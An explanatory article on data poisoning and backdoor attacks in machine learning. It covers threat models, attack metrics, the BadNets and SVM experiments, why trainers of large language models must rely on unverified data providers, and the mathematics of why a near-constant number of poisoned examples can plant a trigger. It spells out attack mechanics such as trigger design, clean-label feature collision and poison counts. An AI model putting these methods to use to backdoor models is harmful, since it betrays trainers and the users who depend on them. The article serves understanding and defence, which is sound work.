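# Trust and train-time attacks: data poisoning and backdoors in collaborative learning and outsourced data collection

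## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and how is their success measured?

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to make the resulting model misbehave. Some attacks make a model worse at its whole job, and some make it wrong about one particular input. Others create a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a chosen signal, called a trigger, appears in the input. The trainer is the person or organisation that trains the model and decides what goes into it. All of these attacks exploit the trainer's usual reliance on data providers, meaning anyone whose text, images, labels or ratings end up in the training set, whether they know it or not.

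### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. For an image classifier, a training example is a picture paired with a label such as "stop sign". The classifier takes in the picture and puts out a probability for each possible label, and a loss function turns the gap between that output and the given label into a single number, small for a good answer and large for a bad one. The training program then works out the gradient, which is to say how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the aim as finding the weights Θ that minimise

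Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th training input, zᵢ its label, F the model and L the loss. Nothing in that sum refers to where an example came from. A poisoned picture contributes a term just as an honest one does, and the training program tries to lower the loss on both.

Large language models are trained in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, usually uses text collected from the web, and the "label" is the next piece of text, which the model has to predict. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model responds, using a smaller set of chosen data, such as example answers written by people or people's ratings of competing answers. At either stage, the trainer can test the model on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. A held-out set of ordinary examples contains no triggers, so this usual check can't reveal a backdoor.

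### Attacks during training and attacks afterwards

An attacker can also target a finished model without interfering with its training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input until the model misclassifies it, perhaps by changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot past its safety restrictions, also target finished models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the stage of the attack as one of its main divisions, with poisoning at training and evasion at deployment. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) examines both attacks against the same classifier. In its poisoning attacks, the attacker damages the model during training and never touches the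 test data.

A backdoor attack requires somebody to add data to the training set and somebody to present the trigger later. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Data Security for Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish backdoors from what they call training-only attacks. The attacker doesn't always have to present the trigger, though. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, list particular words, whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers researchers have used in text, and an ordinary user could presumably write in the triggering style by accident.

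The extra step of tampering with training lets an attacker later fool a sign classifier with nearly any sticker, including a dull one that wouldn't attract attention. If the classifier was trained honestly, the attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to fool it.

### Overall damage, chosen targets and backdoors

The oldest aim of data poisoning is to make a model useless, which the security literature calls availability poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores emails by the words in them. The attacker sends messages that will end up in the training set as spam and fills them with words from legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter gives legitimate mail a higher spam score. Availability poisoning is hard to hide because it lowers the performance metrics that trainers watch, and Vassilev and colleagues note that these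 metrics usually reveal it.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one input or a handful of them, without anyone having to tamper with those inputs at test time. Venomave, for example, makes a speech recogniser misidentify a particular digit spoken by a particular person. Overall accuracy may not reveal such an attack, because one new error in a test set of 10,000 items lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the target may not be in the test set at all. This category overlaps with the previous one, since an attacker can also target a whole subpopulation, such as every record that shares some feature. That affects more inputs but still leaves average accuracy at an acceptable level.

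A backdoor changes the model's answer on any input that carries the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to know in advance which inputs will matter. In images, the trigger may be a visible patch or a faint change spread over the whole image. The attacker can aim for one specific wrong answer, such as having the model classify every marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign, or for any wrong answer.

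### Mislabelled and correctly labelled poison

The simplest form of poisoning, called dirty-label poisoning, uses mislabeled examples, such as a picture of a dog labeled "cat". Anyone who looks at the picture and its label can see the error. The attacker also needs control over the label, which many data providers lack. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a sharing service but antivirus tools assign the labels.

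Clean-label poison carries a label that a human checker would accept. One family of methods, feature collision, shows how that can still do harm. Inside a neural network the early layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layers decide on the label from those. The attacker starts from an honest picture b of the class he wants the model to output, and looks for an altered picture x that minimises

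‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target picture, f gives the features, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the target, and the second keeps the poison looking like the original picture. To a person, the poison looks like a properly labelled cat, but its features are very close to those of the target dog, so a network trained on it may classify the dog as a cat. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the method becomes brittle when the attacker doesn't know the architecture and training settings of the victim's model, because f is then a guess. Clean-label backdoors also typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

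The distinction between clean-label and dirty-label poisoning is less clear in pretraining on text. The label there is the next word, so whoever writes a document also writes its labels. The only remaining difference is whether a reader would find anything odd in the document.

### The parts of a threat model

Claims about poisoning mean little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker can change, what they know and what they want. Two attacks with the same success rate can pose very different risks if one requires full access to the trainer's computers and the other requires only a web page.

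| Part | What it covers | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Control of data | Adding or altering some training examples | Author of a web page that a trainer collects |
| Control of labels | Deciding which answer goes with an example | Paid annotator |
| Control of updates | Sending weight changes to a shared model | Participant in federated learning |
| Control of the training run | Changing the data, settings, code or finished weights | Contractor who trains a model for a client |
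| Knowledge | White-box (everything), grey-box (part), black-box (little or nothing beyond the model's answers) | Black-box for most outsiders, white-box for a worst-case analysis |
| Goal | Overall damage, chosen inputs or a backdoor | Depends on the attacker |

Federated learning, in the third row, is a form of collaborative learning (several parties contributing to one model) in which each party keeps its data and sends only model updates. *Backdoor Attack Scenarios* (Maaroof, 2025), an open textbook chapter, lists it with two other ways a backdoor can reach a victim: a contractor returns a tampered model, or the victim downloads one from a public repository and adapts it. An attacker who edits updates or weights directly is, strictly speaking, doing model poisoning. This can produce the same backdoor, but screening the data would not detect it.

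White-box attacks are often artificial, but researchers study them because a defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything should also hold against one who knows less.

### Four measurements

Four numbers recur in nearly every experiment. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

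In an invented example, a training dataset has 50,000 pictures, 5,000 of each of ten animals. An attacker picks 250 pictures of animals other than cats, adds a small mark to each and changes their labels to "cat". The trainer builds a classifier from all 50,000 pictures and tests it on 10,000 new ones, 1,000 per animal. It labels 9,350 correctly. An experimenter then adds the mark to the 9,000 test pictures that don't show cats, and the classifier labels 8,730 of them "cat".

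| Measurement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | pictures altered | 250 |
| Poison rate | 250 ÷ 50,000 | 0.5% |
| Clean accuracy | 9,350 ÷ 10,000 | 93.5% |
| Attack success rate | 8,730 ÷ 9,000 | 97.0% |

These figures mean little without a baseline. Clean accuracy needs a comparison with a model trained on the same pictures without the poison. If that model scores 93.8%, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and nobody would notice. The ASR leaves out the real cats because a model that ignored the mark would still label most of them "cat", so an attack that did nothing would seem to succeed about 10% of the time. Even with the cats left out, an unpoisoned model mistakes an occasional fox for a cat, and the mark may cover up something useful, so a careful experimenter also runs the marked pictures through such a model.

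The poison rate also depends on the denominator. The 250 pictures are 0.5% of the whole dataset but nearly 5% of everything labelled "cat". In a dataset of five million, the same 250 pictures would be only 0.005%. Whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data is an empirical question, and it matters a good deal to anyone who trains on billions of documents.

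An attack that targets a single image has no set of triggered inputs over which to calculate an attack success rate (ASR), so experimenters must repeat the whole attack on different targets and count the successes. For a chatbot, they must also decide which answers count as successes, and a loose criterion will produce a high ASR.

### Two early experiments

The two experiments that follow are old and used models tiny by present standards, but they set the pattern for much of the later work. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack even earlier, to 2006. It targeted a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

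In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked what was then a standard classifier. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so a fairly small number of examples determine its position. The attack copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label. At each step, it moves that point in the direction that most increases the classifier's error on a separate set of examples, then recomputes the classifier.

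Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers trained with 100 samples to tell apart two handwritten digits (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0). In the runs they show, adding one poisoned point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, clearly more than adding a randomly chosen mislabeled point did. As the attack adjusted the poisoned point, a 7 labeled "1" gradually straightened until it resembled a 1.

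The result is striking for a single example, but one example in about a hundred is a poison rate of roughly 1%, which would be enormous on the web. Results also varied widely between runs. The attacker knew the learning algorithm and the entire training set, which the paper calls generally unrealistic, though it suggests that an attacker could use similar data of his own instead.

Five years later, *BadNets* introduced the backdoor in roughly its present form. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who hires an outside party to train a neural network and accepts the result if it scores well enough on the customer's own held-out data. The contractor controls the whole training run, which gives it far more power than an attacker who can only insert a few examples. It still attacks by poisoning the data, adding copies of some training images with the trigger inserted and the labels changed before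 training the network. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, this worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, a share that a contractor could easily arrange but most outsiders could not.

The main experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, in one of three designs, meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A network trained without the backdoor classified 90.0% of clean images correctly. With a plain yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network classified 89.3% of clean images correctly and misclassified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. For the other two designs, the misclassification rates were 93.7% and 94.2%. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it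 on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used only one photograph, but it showed that the trigger didn't have to be a digital edit.

The averages do not show that, with one of the designs, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked accuracy class by class might well have noticed. The results for a second version of the attack, which aimed to cause any wrong answer, include the honest-network baseline needed to interpret an ASR. The backdoored network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. The honest network classified 82.0% of them correctly, compared with 90.0% of signs without stickers. The sticker alone therefore accounts for 8 percentage points of lost accuracy, and the backdoor for nearly all the rest.

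Gu and colleagues then retrained the last layers of the backdoored American network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might do to adapt a downloaded model. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on stickered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained from a clean American one. The neurons that had responded only to the sticker in the American network did so in the Swedish one too. The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, a drop of 25%, from a variant in which the attacker amplified those neurons twentyfold by editing the weights before release, which someone who supplies only data can't do. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

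## Why does training at scale depend on trusting data providers and partners?

Few organisations own all the text, labels and computers that a large model needs, so trainers get much of this from other people. In *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, a study of several attackers who poison one dataset, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) write that the scale-up of training "depends strongly on the trust between agents", meaning those who contribute the data and those who train on it. Datta and Shadbolt assume this without testing it. It would not hold if trainers could check everything they receive or manage without strangers.

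### The cost of reading the training data

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages roughly three-quarters of a word. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 13 billion weights, using the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight. The largest model therefore needed 260 billion tokens, or about 195 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words a year, so reading the dataset once would take 6,500 person-years. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, it would cost $260 million.

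A model of that size is small by current standards. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, reports a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For Olmo 3, an unusually well-documented family of open models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the amounts of data used at each stage. The same reading speed gives these results:

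| Dataset | Tokens | Words | Person-years to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model of Souly and colleagues | 260 billion | 195 billion | 6,500 |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4, pretraining | 32 trillion | 24 trillion | 800,000 |
| Olmo 3 family, post-training | 45 billion | 34 billion | 1,125 |

The word counts are rough, especially for DeepSeek, whose corpus includes a lot of code and several languages, but an error of a factor of two wouldn't change the conclusion. Olmo 3's post-training data, used for fine-tuning and similar late steps, is less than 1% of the size of the pretraining data, and even that would keep a thousand people busy for a year.

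A trainer can check a sample instead of reading every document. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model with 250 poisoned documents. Someone who reads a random 0.28% of the training documents has an even chance of finding at least one of the 250, because (1 − 0.0028)²⁵⁰ is about one half. Reading that sample would take about 18 person-years for that model, which a large company could afford. For the DeepSeek-V4 corpus it would take about 2,200 person-years, if 250 documents were still enough to plant a backdoor at that size. Both figures assume that the reader recognises poison on sight. The poisoned documents in this experiment broke off into gibberish, which is easy to notice, but an attacker who wants to spread a false claim can write ordinary prose.

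Trainers leave most of the checking to software. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, call modern training sets "beyond what humans can scrutinize" and describe the filters behind Dolma 3, the dataset for Olmo 3. Simple rules discard pages that come from blocklisted addresses, have an odd length, or contain too many symbols or a lot of repetition. One classifier then keeps pages it rates more than 65% likely to be in English, and another scores their quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 9.67 billion web documents in the starting pool and 3.15 billion in the final pretraining mix, after filtering and selection. But these filters measure how closely a page resembles decent writing, which a competent attacker can produce. DeepSeek also filters out mass-produced and templated pages, to avoid the decline in quality that training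 on machine-made text can cause. That might catch careless poisoning in bulk, although DeepSeek doesn't present it as a security measure.

The first option is therefore mostly unavailable for pretraining. "Trust" may be too strong a word for what remains, because a company that collects billions of pages has no opinion of their authors. It relies on nearly all of them having no interest in its model.

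### Six forms of reliance

The web is only one source of material that a trainer can't fully check. The table lists the information a trainer typically has for judging each source.

| Form of reliance | What the trainer sees | What it can check | What it takes on faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The text and its address on the day of collection | Language, length, repetition, general quality | Who wrote the page, and why |
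| Paid labels and ratings | The answers, often with an ID for each worker | Agreement between workers; answers to questions with known solutions | Honesty on items that only one person labelled |
| Data vendors | The finished dataset and the vendor's description | A sample of the data; the effect on test scores | The vendor's sources, staff and security |
| Synthetic text from other models | The text, plus the prompts if the trainer ran the model | Correctness where a program can verify it, as in some maths and code | That the other model has no backdoor or slant to pass on |
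| Private data held by partners | Each partner's model update, or only the sum of all updates | The size and direction of visible updates; the shared model's accuracy | The data and labels behind each update |
| Rented computation | Logs, saved weights and the final model | Test scores; a repeat of part of the run on other machines | That the operator ran the trainer's code unchanged |

Souly and colleagues point out that trainers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning web data. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a third-party data provider who supplies a small part of the fine-tuning data and can't change the training code, the settings or users' later inputs. In their main instruction-following task,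 the attacker controlled 364 of about 36,400 examples, a poison rate of 1%. Across that task and two classification tasks, they report attack success rates above 98.25% on four models of about seven billion weights each. They also report that performance on ordinary inputs fell very little in most cases.

One person could read all 36,400 examples in about six weeks if they average 100 words each. A company that adapts an existing model with a small dataset is therefore choosing to rely on its vendor, whereas the trainer of DeepSeek-V4 has no such choice. Even so, someone who read every example might not notice anything wrong.

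Private data poses a harder problem, because hospitals or phone owners may join a federated learning project precisely so that nobody else sees their records. Each participant fully controls its own data, labels and updates. Goldblum and colleagues describe a further conflict between privacy and security. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to mask each update before it reaches the central server, which protects the participants but prevents anyone from screening their updates individually.

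Developers also routinely rent computing power. Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 graphics processors in a cluster managed by another company, Prime Intellect, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). Prime Intellect had less control than the contractor in BadNets, but whoever runs the machines could in principle alter the data or the weights. Software arguably belongs in the table as a seventh row. The Trinity team tried a series of nightly builds of PyTorch, the open-source training library, until one ran well on its new chips. Datta and Shadbolt list tampered code among the known ways to introduce a backdoor.

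### The limits of a test set

A trainer who can't check what data providers and partners supply can still test the finished model, and this works well for ordinary faults. If the model correctly handles 10,000 prompts drawn at random from normal use, the trainer can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate on prompts from the same source is below about 0.03%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 10,000 less than one time in twenty.

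That figure is an average over the prompts people normally send. Suppose a backdoor responds to a phrase found in one ordinary prompt in a billion. The chance that any of the 10,000 test prompts includes the phrase is about one in 100,000, but the attacker knows the phrase and can put it in every prompt he sends. The model's failure rate is then close to zero for the public and close to 100% for the attacker, and the test result is accurate only for the public.

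Datta and Shadbolt's results with a single attacker show that a model can score well on validation data and still contain a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, their backdoored model was 84.5% accurate on the defender's validation data, yet it gave the attacker's chosen label to 89.8% of pictures containing the trigger. On handwritten digits, validation accuracy was 99.7% and the attack succeeded on 100% of pictures containing the trigger. The defender could inspect the whole pooled dataset but did not know which pictures the attacker had altered.

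The defender's validation data was also a problem because it came from the same pool as the training data. Any poisoned pictures in it carried the attacker's labels, so when the trigger made the model predict those labels, the predictions counted as correct. A trainer can avoid this by collecting test data separately, but that data will still contain no triggers unless somebody guesses what they are.

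Testers are also unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years. The trigger may not even be a short phrase. Careful testing is still worthwhile, because testers who deliberately try to break a model cover a wider range of inputs than everyday use does, and separating results by class can expose a clumsy attack, as it might have done with one of the BadNets stickers. But testing can't rule out a backdoor if the attacker chose the trigger to evade it.

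### Licensed, curated and synthetic data

The other way to avoid relying on strangers is to stop using their data. A trainer can license a publisher's archive, buy a curated dataset or have a model write the text. This improves protection because a supplier under contract can be identified and has something to lose, and an outsider can no longer add data to the dataset just by putting up a web page.

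Size is the first obstacle, because sources large enough to matter in pretraining tend to be too large for anyone to read through. *Olmo 3* explains that its developers consider a source for pretraining only if it could yield enough tokens to affect the model's abilities at that scale, and that small but valuable sources may fit better in a later stage. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, make up 76.1% of the tokens in the pretraining mix, and academic documents another 13.6%. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents available in Dolma 3.

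Arcee outsourced more of its data curation than most developers do. A vendor, DatologyAI, curated all the pretraining data for Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by having a model rephrase selected high-quality web documents, for instance as questions and answers. Staff from DatologyAI and Prime Intellect co-wrote the model's report, so Arcee worked closely with its suppliers and probably knew more about them than an ordinary customer would.

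Training on rephrased documents still means partly trusting strangers, because the documents began as web pages. Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting affects poisoned text. It removed the signal from crude material, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. Such claims would be expected to survive because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original.

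Synthetic text can also pass through several companies. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rephrase web text from 110 Common Crawl snapshots into 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA publishes much of its training data for others to use. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that such NVIDIA data make up about 70% of Motif Technologies' 12.5-trillion-token corpus, after extra filtering of some parts. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), two categories of synthetic web text account for 30% of a mix of roughly 23 trillion tokens, and the sources include many NVIDIA datasets. *EngGPT2* (2026), also described as "sovereign" in its subtitle, uses instruction data that NVIDIA generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models.

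A sentence in Motif's corpus may therefore have gone from an unknown web author to Common Crawl, then through Qwen3 and NVIDIA's filters, before Motif applied its own. Each stage may remove poison, but someone could also add it there. Motif can inspect the published text but may not notice a slant that the rephrasing model introduced across millions of documents. A fault in a widely shared dataset would also affect many models. However, a public dataset gets scrutiny from outsiders that a private one doesn't, and none of these reports gives any reason to think someone has tampered with NVIDIA's data.

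The case for curated data is strongest when the attacker has few resources and can edit a web page but can't break into a vendor. It is weaker when the attacker is a dishonest employee of that vendor. Trainers have some choice about whom they rely on but much less about whether to rely on anyone, so Datta and Shadbolt's premise still holds in a modified form.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

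Developers vary widely in how much they reveal about their data suppliers. *Olmo 3* gives token and document counts for each type of source. NVIDIA describes individual datasets that it has released. Those described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) include 173 billion tokens of GitHub code, gathered up to September 2025, and collections of synthetic legal text. Motif names the NVIDIA datasets it used but says this isn't a full list of its training data. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions web pages, mathematics, code and long documents such as scientific papers, but names no suppliers.

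All of these developers release their models' weights, so their reports are poor evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those companies have larger budgets, which may let them buy more licensed text and human labelling, and they can generate synthetic data with their own models instead of a competitor's.

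## How do a few corrupted examples change what a model learns?

A trainer whose dataset contains poison is minimising a weighted average of two losses without knowing it. If a fraction ε of the training examples is poisoned, the objective is

(1 − ε) C(θ) + ε P(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, C is the average loss on clean examples and P the average loss on poisoned ones. At a poison rate of 0.5%, the clean loss counts 199 times as much as the poison loss, so the poison ought to lose. It does lose wherever the two conflict, which is to say wherever lowering one loss raises the other. A backdoor mostly avoids the conflict. Clean inputs don't contain the trigger, so a model flexible enough to tell triggered inputs from clean ones can give the right answer on the clean inputs and the attacker's answer on the others. Both losses can then fall close to zero, and it hardly matters how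 little weight the poison carries.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes how a small amount of poison affects a model near a well-defined minimum of the loss on clean data. The poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to the poison rate, ε. Because this loss has zero slope at its minimum, the shift raises it only in proportion to ε², so cutting the poison rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the damage on clean data a hundredfold. But the proof requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, and backdoors work through directions in which it barely curves or doesn't curve at all.

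### A weight that clean data never moves

The simplest such direction is a single weight. A logistic classifier adds up its weighted inputs into a score z and converts the score into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose it has to decide whether a road sign is a speed-limit sign (label 1) or a stop sign (label 0). Now give it one extra input s, which is 0 in all clean data and 1 when the trigger is present, and call the weight on that input v. The score is

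z = a + v·s

where a is the contribution of everything else in the picture. For an example with label y, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to v is (σ(z) − y)·s.

On a clean example, s is 0, so the gradient with respect to v is always zero and no amount of clean data changes v. On a poisoned stop sign, s and the label are both 1, so the gradient is σ(z) − 1. This is always negative, so training raises v.

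To flip a prediction, v has to outweigh the evidence in the rest of the picture:

| Confidence that the sign is a stop sign | Score without the trigger | v needed for an even chance of "speed limit" | v needed for 99% "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −2.2 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 99% | −4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | −6.9 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 99.99% | −9.2 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Each extra nine in the model's confidence, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds only about 2.3 to the weight required. Suppose training processes one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.1, and the other weights stay where clean data put them. For a stop sign that the model recognises with 99% confidence, v starts at zero, and it takes about 56 poisoned examples to give the wrong answer an even chance, 157 to give it a 90% chance and 1,080 to give it a 99% chance. Later examples change v less because the push, 1 − σ(z),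 shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the attacker's label. These counts are the same whether there are ten thousand clean examples or ten million.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove a more general version of this. If clean data doesn't vary at all along the direction of the poison, as with a pixel that is black in every picture, one strong enough poisoned example can plant the backdoor, and the strength required doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The best linear model trained with the poison then behaves identically on clean inputs to the best one trained without it. If clean data does vary along that direction, the poisoned example has to outweigh the combined gradient of all the clean examples, and the strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to their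 number. An example that extreme might be easy to spot, but the paper doesn't analyze detection.

Real data usually falls between these cases. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) show that triggers work best in the directions along which clean data varies least, because the clean data has little signal there to counteract them. They also trained an image network on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. With the trigger strength fixed at test time, the attack success rate rose and then fell as they made the training trigger stronger. The logistic example shows why. If s were 10 instead of 1 in the poisoned training examples, a weight of about 1 would be enough to fit them, and a later trigger with s equal to 1 would shift the score by only about 1.

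### How a network builds its own trigger detector

A neural network has to construct its own feature for detecting a trigger, like the neurons in BadNets that responded only to the sticker. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies this with a model of a single neuron that has a linear part and a squared part. Without poison, the squared part settles at zero. Poisoned examples make it nonzero, and it then responds strongly to inputs that lie far along the trigger's direction. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to the square of the poison rate.

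They compare this neuron with a linear classifier, which can't learn new features. The neuron's ability to learn features makes a fainter trigger sufficient. To keep the same success rate with a hundredth of the poison, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the neuron needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. This is because the required strength rises as the square root of the dilution for the linear classifier, but as the fourth root for the neuron. They report attack success rates of 97% for the neuron and 15% for the linear classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits, using the same trigger and poisoning 1% of one class.

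The exact results assume bell-shaped data and a neuron already pointed in the best direction for detecting the trigger, so the numbers shouldn't be carried over to a large network. (The text also states that a trigger is cheaper where the data varies a lot. The formula divides the trigger's strength by the spread of the data along its direction, which gives the opposite and agrees with Flynn and colleagues.)

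Experiments on full networks suggest that trigger detectors are easy to learn. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned example and always goes with the same answer, whereas cats appear in many poses. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, and that most examples with very low loss are poisoned. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and found that two attacks with small patches as triggers still succeeded 100% of the time at a poison rate of 1%, while two attacks that spread a faint trigger over the whole picture did not. The patch triggers also kept working despite small pixel changes that would normally alter the network's prediction.

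### Why the poison count can matter more than the poison rate

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents works across language models of different sizes, but it explains only part of that finding. If the clean data grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, the poison rate falls twentyfold, and their law still requires a trigger about 2.1 times as strong. Their analysis describes a model that has settled at the minimum of its loss, whereas large language models typically see most of their pretraining data only about once. Counting the steps of a single pass gives a different answer.

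Take n training examples, of which nₚ are poisoned, and let the training program go through them once in random batches of B. It makes n/B steps. At each step it averages the gradients over the batch and moves the weights by that average times the learning rate η. A fraction nₚ/n of a typical batch is poisoned. If g is the average push that a poisoned example gives to the trigger weight, the expected movement per step is η × (nₚ/n) × g, and over the whole pass

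(n/B) × η × (nₚ/n) × g = η nₚ g / B

The dataset size n cancels. Extra clean data weakens the poison's share of each step but adds steps in exactly the same proportion.

Suppose there are 1,000 poisoned examples, a batch size of 100, a learning rate of 1 and an average push of 0.5. With 100,000 training examples, the program takes 1,000 steps, each moving v by 0.005 on average. With ten million training examples, it takes 100,000 steps, each moving v by 0.00005 on average. In both cases v ends at 5, which is enough to flip a prediction held with 99% confidence.

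The cancellation depends on the number of steps growing with the data. If the program takes a fixed number of steps, T, and computes each from the entire dataset, the total movement is T × η × (nₚ/n) × g, so doubling the data roughly halves it. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) tests this difference on a small scale in fine-tuning. When every step used the full dataset, the attack success rates on three tasks were 72%, 92% and 74%. Doubling the clean data, from 200 examples to 400 in two tasks and from 100 to 200 in the third, brought all three rates to zero. With batches of 32 and the same number of passes, the attack still partly worked after the doubling. The paper attributes this to the noise in small batches, but the extra steps could also explain it, since small batches give many updates per pass and full-dataset training gives only one.

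### Where the single-pass argument fails

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate and batch size, poisoned examples placed at random in the training data, and a trigger weight that only those examples change. Most of these assumptions fail in large training runs, and the failures don't all shift the result in the same direction.

Most large models use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. That size is tiny for a weight that usually gets no gradient, so a rare poisoned example moves the weight much further than the formula predicts. The step also depends less on the batch size B, because a larger batch shrinks both the gradient and the divisor. With plain gradient descent, however, trainers who use larger batches for larger datasets dilute the poison unless they raise the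 learning rate to match.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes the poison rate matter again. Suppose the objective includes a penalty of 0.00005 × v², and training continues until v stops changing. With 250 poisoned examples among 50,000, v settles at about 6.5, and the model gives an 87% probability of "speed limit" to a stop sign it would otherwise recognise with 99% confidence. With the same 250 among five million, v settles at about 0.5 and the probability is under 2%. Training may end before v settles, however. At a learning rate of 0.1, this penalty takes about 69,000 steps to halve a weight that no further poisoned examples affect, so it has little effect in a run of 5,000 steps and a large one in a run of five million.

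In a real network, the trigger also shares weights with ordinary tasks, and later clean training can overwrite what the model learned from the poison. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate slowly declined, and the speed of the decline varied with how they had arranged the poison in the batches, but with no clear pattern. The effect of poison near the end of training has less time to fade, and the formula doesn't account for this.

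Souly and colleagues also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when the poison was packed densely into batches, up to half of each batch. The formula gives the same total for packed and scattered poison. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but did not test this. An adaptive optimiser might produce the same pattern, because with one, a batch with five times the poison doesn't lead to a step five times as large.

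The single-pass formula therefore suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters, but it can't predict how many an attacker needs.

### Poison that contradicts clean data

Suppose the attacker leaves out the trigger, so that 5,000 plain stop signs have the right label and 250 similar ones are labelled "speed limit". Every picture now pushes on the same weights. These pushes balance when the model gives "speed limit" a probability equal to its share of the labels, 250 out of 5,250, or 4.8%. The model still predicts "stop". With 10,000 honest pictures the share falls to 2.4%, so here more clean data does dilute the poison. To flip the answer, the attacker would need more pictures than everybody else combined, or a target that few honest examples resemble.

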